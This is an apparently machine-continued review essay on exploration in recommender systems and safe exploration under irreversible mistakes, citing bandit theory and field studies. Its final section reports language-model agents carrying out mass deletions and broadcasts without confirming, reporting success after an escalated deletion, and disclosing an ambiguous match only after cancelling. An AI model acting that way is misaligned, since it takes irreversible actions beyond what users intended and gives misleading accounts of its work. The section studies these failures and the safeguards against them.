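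They then hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. Fewer users a day had a satisfying visit, with satisfaction predicted from surveys, and the loss grew over time. This is only indirect evidence for the value of exploring, since losing random videos is not the same as gaining new ones. More direct evidence comes from a six-week trial of a ranking system based on Thompson sampling. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics.

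Pinterest uses LinUCB's formula with features taken from the last layer of a neural network. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running comparison in which Pinterest hides all newly created content from some users and an equal amount of randomly chosen content from the others. Gains in retention eventually outweighed the early losses from exploration. The number of successful content providers also rose by 99% from 2024 to 2025. Exploration bonuses were not solely responsible for these gains, because Pinterest was also correcting its models' bias against new items. On one part of the site, better ranking features raised engagement with little-seen items by 18.5%. A simple UCB bonus raised it by 3.1%, and the LinUCB version added another 5.3%.

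*From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that showing unfamiliar items at random brought no significant benefit on the shopping platform Taobao. Engagement fell by 0.17%, which was not statistically significant. Showing items that the ranking model had scored highly but never displayed worked better.

These results are good evidence that exploration helps platforms find things people will engage with. To conclude that it also makes a recommender better for its users, we need three further assumptions: that clicks measure what users value, that seeing an item doesn't change the user, and that the users who are experimented on also benefit from what the platform learns.

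### Clicks as a measure of value

Suppose that 12% of viewers click item A and 3% judge it worthwhile, while 10% click item B and 8% judge it worthwhile. If the reward is clicks, B is the worse arm, with a gap of 0.02. An algorithm with sublinear regret will eventually show A almost every time, and users will keep getting about five fewer worthwhile views per hundred recommendations than if it showed B.

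Better exploration makes this worse. For a million views, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 7,000 showings of B, so a learner who matched it would lose her users nearly 50,000 worthwhile views, compared with 25,000 if she chose by coin toss. More click data wouldn't help, because her estimates of the click rates are correct.

The evidence on how often real recommenders face such a pair is mixed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets that the site's engagement-based ranking had picked for them and the ten latest from accounts they followed. Overall, people wanted the algorithm's picks slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted its political picks less, by 0.18, and those picks were much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found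 that the same ranking makes people spend more time on the site. Engagement therefore carries some information about what people want, but in this study it favoured political tweets that they wanted less. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The study excluded people without this gap between preference and behaviour, so it can't show how common the gap is. When participants built a feed for an invented person, they favoured accuracy and diversity, and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement. But choosing for someone else may reveal people's ideals more than their wants. Edelman,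 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that behaviour reflects impulse, social pressure and addiction as well as values, and that separating these requires a judgement from outside the data.

Users could try to train a recommendation algorithm by refusing items they don't value. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to start on an item and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. If a tempting item holds her for 30 minutes on average and a more rewarding one for 10, a platform that maximizes minutes will prefer the tempting item unless she refuses it more than two-thirds of the time. Each refusal leaves her worse off at first and benefits her only later. In the model, users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, while other users get recommendations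 that suit the platform.

### Whether showing an item changes the user

In the basic bandit problem, the coins stay the same whatever the learner does. A recommender, however, affects its own data and possibly the people it serves. The clearest experiment on how a recommender affects its data comes from one of China's largest short-video platforms, which had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and that engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

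Their explanation is that the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content and, because it rarely showed them any, collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign forced it to explore, and its recommendations then changed. Exploration broke the feedback loop, as its advocates would hope, but the newly found interest also kept people up at night. The usage data don't show whether they were glad of it. The effect is also large for one short video that only 18% of the treatment group received (against 2% of the control group), so a replication would be useful.

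Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed an existing taste, but a recommender might also create tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences change with what they see. A recommender trained for long-run engagement has an incentive to make users easier to satisfy, and in the simulation it pushed their preferences towards a single point. A recommender that maximized only immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. A contextual bandit that counts clicks also maximizes only immediate engagement, so it has no incentive to plan changes in users' tastes, but it can still cause them. The simulation can't show how strong the effect is in real life, and Carroll and colleagues say nobody has measured how much unwanted influence of this sort occurs in practice.

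There is now some field evidence that a feed can change its readers' political views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm engaged more and moved towards conservative positions; for example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse this, apparently because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effect from switching the algorithm off, but most of their participants had probably used it for years. The X study found no significant change in partisanship, and it tested one company's ranking algorithm,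 not exploration itself.

It is also unclear whether recommenders narrow people's tastes. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes some research in which individuals explore more while overall demand concentrates on fewer items, and other research in which individuals' own choices narrow.

### Who pays for exploration

A user who sits through a dull video so that the system can learn about it usually benefits not from that video but from the ones other users sat through. If everyone takes turns often enough, everyone can be better off, and this seems plausible for regular users of a large platform. Someone who visits once and leaves sits through the dull video without getting the benefit.

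The burden also depends on how many people share a user's tastes. Suppose it takes 1,000 showings to learn whether a certain kind of reader likes a new item. That is one showing per thousand readers in a group of a million, with the rest benefiting, but one per reader in a group of a thousand. LinUCB places this heavier burden on small groups by giving a larger bonus for unfamiliar readers. But small groups also have the most to lose if the system doesn't explore, because they then get whatever the majority likes. How active a user is matters less. Su and colleagues found that their model's uncertainty was higher for new and unpopular videos, but about the same for light and heavy users. Most exploration on such a platform is therefore done to learn about items, and the makers of those items gain from it whether or not the viewers do.

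Doctors ask patients before enrolling them in a trial, but website visitors seldom know which items in their feed are experiments. When an experiment risks only a few seconds of boredom, a general notice seems reasonable to me, but only if users can also opt out.

The sleep campaign enrolled a tenth of the users of a platform with over 400 million daily visitors, and it caused some of them to lose sleep. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) states that research on exploration usually treats more exploration as desirable until accuracy drops sharply, although it may stop being useful to users before then.

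### Remedies

In the example of items A and B, the simplest fix is to change the reward and keep the bandit algorithm. If 500 viewers of each item said whether it was worthwhile, the difference between 3% and 8% would be about three and a half standard errors. The reward can still include clicks. If each worthwhile view adds the equivalent of at least 0.4 clicks to the reward, A loses its lead. Few items on a real platform would get 500 answers, so platforms have to predict most answers, as Su and colleagues did when they counted satisfied users.

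Survey answers have biases of their own. Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly twenty tweets per person by what that person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, that hostility fell substantially, without showing readers more tweets from their own side. Re-ranking so few tweets is only a small test of what a platform could do.

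A publisher can also set the mix of topics directly. In *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) multiply each article's probability by the ratio of its category's target share to its current share, so an article's probability is doubled if its category has a 4% share and a target of 8%. On past data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, moving towards the editors' own mix made click predictions slightly more accurate, while moving towards equal shares for all categories generally made them less accurate. The targets express the editors' values, which readers may not share.

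User controls leave more of the choice to the user. In Shirali's model, even a "not this" button that takes an extra click greatly reduces how far ahead the user has to look. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) makes exploration a layer that can be switched on or off, which would go some way towards consent. In offline tests, switching it on made recommendation lists more varied and less predictable. But Kim and colleagues note that people often struggle to use such controls and don't understand how their actions shape the feed.

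Carroll and colleagues propose to limit the change in preferences itself. They estimate how a user's preferences would have drifted under a recommender that picks at random, and treat that drift as safe. The penalty is

$$\sum_t E\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chose at time t, $u_t$ her preferences under the actual recommender and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ her preferences under the random one. If she values an item at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.4 after the safe drift, the difference of 0.5 counts against the recommender. In simulation, a recommender trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still got engagement. The penalty is deliberately cautious, and it would also count against a recommender that led someone to a lasting love of jazz, which is the kind of discovery that exploration is supposed to make possible.

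## Exploring when mistakes can be permanent

A recommender that shows someone a dull video can show a better one a minute later. Ordinary regret bounds assume that the learner can recover from a mistake in this way. UCB1, for example, begins by pulling every arm once. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a single pull can lose at most 1, and over enough rounds that loss has almost no effect on the average. The assumption fails when a drug can kill the patient or a command can delete the only copy of a file.

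Averages can also hide permanent losses. Suppose an arm either triples a learner's savings or wipes them out, each with probability 1/2. Her expected savings grow by half each round and reach about 58 times the starting sum after ten rounds, but only one learner in 1,024 has anything left by then. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) is a tutorial on such processes, in which the average over many runs can differ from the average over time within a single run.

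*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration, which engineers had long worked on, as one of five research problems about accidents with AI. It gives the example of a cleaning robot that should try different ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The robot could make this mistake even if its reward were exactly right, so the problem is separate from the badly chosen rewards of some recommenders. Designers can sometimes hard-code safe behavior, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for a program that runs a power grid.

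For harder cases, Amodei and colleagues describe six approaches. The learner can consider risk as well as average reward, copy demonstrations, practise in a simulator, explore only where even the worst action would do limited harm, take only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, or check with a human. Which of these help depends on whether "safe" means that the total loss stays within a limit or that the learner never makes certain errors.

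### Limiting the total loss

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company whose website brings in a steady income. The manager wants to try other designs, but the company can't afford for its total earnings ever to fall more than 10% below what the current design would have earned by then. The current design is the baseline arm, a familiar option known to be acceptable. Let $\mu_0$ be its average reward and α the fraction the company can afford to lose. After any number of rounds t, the average rewards of the arms pulled so far must add up to at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$. The budget is the amount by which this sum exceeds the minimum.

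Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as any UCB rule does. Before pulling it, the learner calculates what her budget would be after the pull if this arm and all the others she has tried had mean rewards equal to their lower confidence bounds. If this budget is zero or more, she pulls the arm. Otherwise she pulls the baseline arm, which adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget.

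If the baseline arm yields an average reward of 0.5 per round and the learner may lose at most 10% of that, she must average at least 0.45. Each baseline pull puts her 0.05 above this requirement. She knows nothing about a new arm, so its lower bound is 0 and the first trial may put her 0.45 below. She therefore pulls the baseline arm nine times before trying the new one. A single result hardly narrows the range of plausible averages for the new arm, so she pulls the baseline nine more times before the second trial.

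Suppose the baseline is coin B, which she knows lands heads half the time, and the new arm is coin A, whose 0.6 chance of heads she doesn't know. In a rough calculation using the simplest confidence bounds from Wu and colleagues and a 1% chance of failure, she repeats this pattern for about the first hundred tosses of A. A's lower bound then rises above zero, and she needs B less often. She stops using B for good after about 1,600 tosses of it, which yield about 160 fewer heads than the same number of tosses of A would have. Without the limit, she would have lost almost nothing, because A's upper bound would probably have stayed above 0.5 from the start.

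With K new arms and n rounds, Wu and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the usual worst-case regret of a UCB rule, and the second is the price of the limit. Halving the permitted loss doubles this price. They also prove a lower bound. Any algorithm that respects the limit has, on some set of arms, regret of at least a constant times $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, so the price is unavoidable up to the factor L. A simpler plan is to pull the baseline arm until the savings cover everything that a UCB rule could lose. That plan multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example, instead of adding a term to it.

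This guarantee is about expected rewards and holds only with high probability, so the company's actual takings could still fall below the limit. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, solved this problem for rewards between 0 and 1. Their learner counts the rewards she has received, and tries a new arm only if she would stay above the limit even with no reward from it. The limit then holds with certainty, and the added regret doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but she has to know the baseline arm's reward in advance, at least to within a range.

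Both methods depend on knowing the worst possible result of a single pull. Nine baseline pulls are enough to cover a first trial only because the new arm can't pay less than 0. If a pull could lose 1,000, she would need about 20,000 baseline pulls first, and if the loss had no limit, no number of baseline pulls would be enough. A budget also treats every loss as something earlier gains can make up for. A hospital that keeps its overall recovery rate within 10% of the usual one satisfies the condition, even if every patient who tried the new drug died.

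### Heaven or Hell

The stricter kind of safety rules out such deaths regardless of the total. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every policy the learner follows along the way to be safe, not only the final one.

Without further assumptions, no learner can be this safe and also be sure of doing well. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent cannot tell which is which. A bandit learner would try both arms, but this agent gets only one try. If the rewards are 1 and 0, any rule for choosing, including a coin toss, has at least a 50% chance of leading to Hell in one of the two possible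 worlds. Expected regret in that world is at least about half the number of rounds.

One response is to lower the standard and judge the agent only on how well it does from its current situation. An agent in Hell then counts as optimal, because no other action would help. An agent that always reaches this standard in the long run is called asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this weaker standard is dangerous.

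Their theorem applies to agents guaranteed to become optimal, in this forgiving sense, in every computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It also assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Applied to the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because in the real world a person can destroy themselves with something as simple as a pen.

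The proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried a dangerous course of action five times and never tries it again. Its experience also fits a second world, identical so far, in which a sixth try would bring maximal reward forever. In that world the agent would fall short of the optimum forever, which contradicts its guarantee. So it has to try a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh. If each try carries at least a 1% chance of destruction, the chance of surviving k tries is at most $0.99^k$, which goes to zero. UCB1 also returns to neglected arms, because an arm's bonus keeps growing until the learner tries it again, but with coins the learner loses only a few heads by doing so.

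The theorem sets no time limit on the disaster, which may be very far off. It also implies no danger in an environment that contains none. A chess program, for example, can't destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues don't consider it incapacitated. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't cover agents with weaker guarantees. A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximizes its expected discounted reward under its prior, may stop exploring for good, as the learner using the Gittins index did when she gave up on coin A.

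Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One arm always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but with probability 1/2 that round never comes. Trying the second arm once at the start is worth 0.5875 a round on average, which beats 0.5. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks with the first arm. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. Bayesian agents still aren't safe, since one with a bad prior could enter a trap long before it stopped exploring.

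If a method can't assume that mistakes are recoverable, it has to assume something else to do better than guessing between Heaven and Hell. The main candidates are that the agent can do nothing without causing harm, that it has a mentor, or that it has prior knowledge of what is safe.

### Doing nothing

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a learner that sees an input in each round, a list of n numbers describing the case, and either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits to a policy it already has. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unbounded. They assume that the policy's reward is positive in the most familiar case and changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. An input's distance from the familiar case therefore limits how negative the reward can be.

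They first prove that caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, then for some reward function, any learner who always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. This result applies to every algorithm that starts by trying each option once. Their second theorem shows that caution may not be enough. Suppose there are T rounds and every input lies at distance T from the familiar case. The reward for committing may be 1 every time, or it may be 1 − LT. With a million rounds and L = 1, a learner who always abstains could miss out on a total reward of a million, while one who commits even once could lose 999,999, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

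Their own algorithm works between these extremes. The learner trusts only inputs within a distance of ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds, and always abstains beyond it. She divides the trusted region into small cubes and keeps committing in each cube until even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is negative. With L = 1, a single mistake can cost her no more than about 14. For any fixed distribution of inputs, her regret is sublinear, at most of order

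$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\times(\text{share of inputs beyond distance } \ln T).$$

The second term can shrink very slowly. If the share of inputs beyond distance r falls like 1/r, she still abstains in about 7% of a million rounds and never learns whether those abstentions were necessary.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, because a long enough game would make up for any of them. The model therefore fits a financial loss better than a death. Abstaining must also be safe for the model to apply, and in the middle of a task it often isn't. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

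Caution also sacrifices more reward when danger is unlikely. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this on two arms in a world that may be safe or risky. The cautious agent does not estimate how likely the risky world is and prepares for the worst case. When the world was risky only 1% of the time, its regret was substantially higher than that of ordinary Bayesian learners, including one that used Thompson sampling.

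### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues replace the safe default with a mentor the agent can ask for help. The agent compares its situation with those in which it has already asked. If the mentor took the action the agent is considering in a similar enough situation, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer. This assumes local generalization, which means that what the mentor does in one situation works almost as well in a similar one.

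Regret now means how much less the agent earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that goes to Hell gets no credit for making the best of it. Over T rounds, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and the regret has a further factor of ln T. Both are sublinear, so the agent eventually needs almost no help and does nearly as well as the mentor. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of possible situations, so that with enough time the agent could ask about every one.

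But "eventually" can be a very long time. With n = 10 the exponent is 21/22, and a million raised to that power is about 530,000. If the constants in the bound are 1, the agent may ask for help in more than half of all rounds. Reducing that share to a tenth would take $10^{22}$ rounds. The bound on regret has an extra factor of ln T, about 14, which raises it above a million, more than the agent could lose. With n = 1, the formula gives only about 32,000 questions. These are upper limits, and a real agent might do much better, especially if it started with a record of past cases. But ten numbers are very few for describing a patient or a street, so the theorem gives little assurance for the applications that motivated it.

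An agent can also let the mentor do all its exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which defers to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that its chance of deferring goes to zero and that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that took 30 points from the agent at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred in about 7% of steps and earned more than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it can still fall into a trap while exploiting.

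### Starting from what is known to be safe

With some prior knowledge, a learner may need neither a mentor nor the option of doing nothing. Amodei and colleagues point out that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little knowledge to see which is safer.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a mathematical version. The learner starts in a set of states that she knows to be safe, and has a limit L on how fast safety can change with distance. She adds a new state only if

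$$(\text{lowest plausible safety of a known state}) - L\times(\text{distance to the new state}) \ge \text{required level}.$$

If a robot's safety score at one spot is at least 3 above the required level and can fall by at most 2 per metre, everything within 1.5 metres is safe. The robot can then take measurements there and extend the safe region. With high probability, it never enters an unsafe state. This guarantee fails if the score can fall faster than assumed, as it would near the edge of a cliff. The robot may also never reach a safe region that lies beyond a dangerous one.

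A simulator lets the learner make mistakes where they do no harm. But Amodei and colleagues expect some real-world exploration will always be necessary, because simulators can't capture every complex situation. They suggest learning about the dangers in simulation and then exploring more cautiously in the real world.

The learner can also estimate directly whether she could undo an action. This matters most for robots that learn without anyone to reset them. A robot with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting permanently stuck at each step has a 37% chance of still moving after 10,000 steps, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance after 100,000. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a "reversibility shield" for such robots. The shield estimates the chance of getting back to a starting state after each possible action, and overrides the robot's choice when that chance is too low. The estimates rely on an oracle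 that labels the irreversible states, so someone still has to know which states those are. A rival method that plans whole trajectories eventually avoided traps, but fell into many early in learning.

### Language-model agents

Language models now work as agents that can delete files, cancel orders and send messages. In recent tests, their mistakes mostly came from acting without checking, not from exploring. But deciding whether to check is similar to deciding whether to explore, since asking the user a question takes little effort and can prevent a permanent error.

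*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes models that carried out mass deletions and public broadcasts without asking for confirmation. In one case, the instructions escalated from archiving selected items to a sweeping deletion. This should have suggested a mistake, but the model carried out the instructions and reported success. These cases were chosen to illustrate a type of failure, so they don't show how common it is.

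*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a test in which a request to cancel something matched more than one record. In 63% of the runs in which the model Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with the cancellation, it told the user about the other match only afterward. In those runs, then, it had the information it needed to ask first. This result covers one fairly small model in one condition, and other agents may do better or worse.

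Simple safeguards help considerably. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of mistakes, and the agents often damaged correct work while trying to fix it. One safeguard blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence that others could check or the user confirmed a second time. For GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3 together, this cut the over-correction rate from about 42% to 12%. A written rule that required such evidence but blocked nothing did almost as well, at 13%. Blocking doesn't rely on the agent to follow the rule, but it works only for actions that someone has recognized in advance as destructive.
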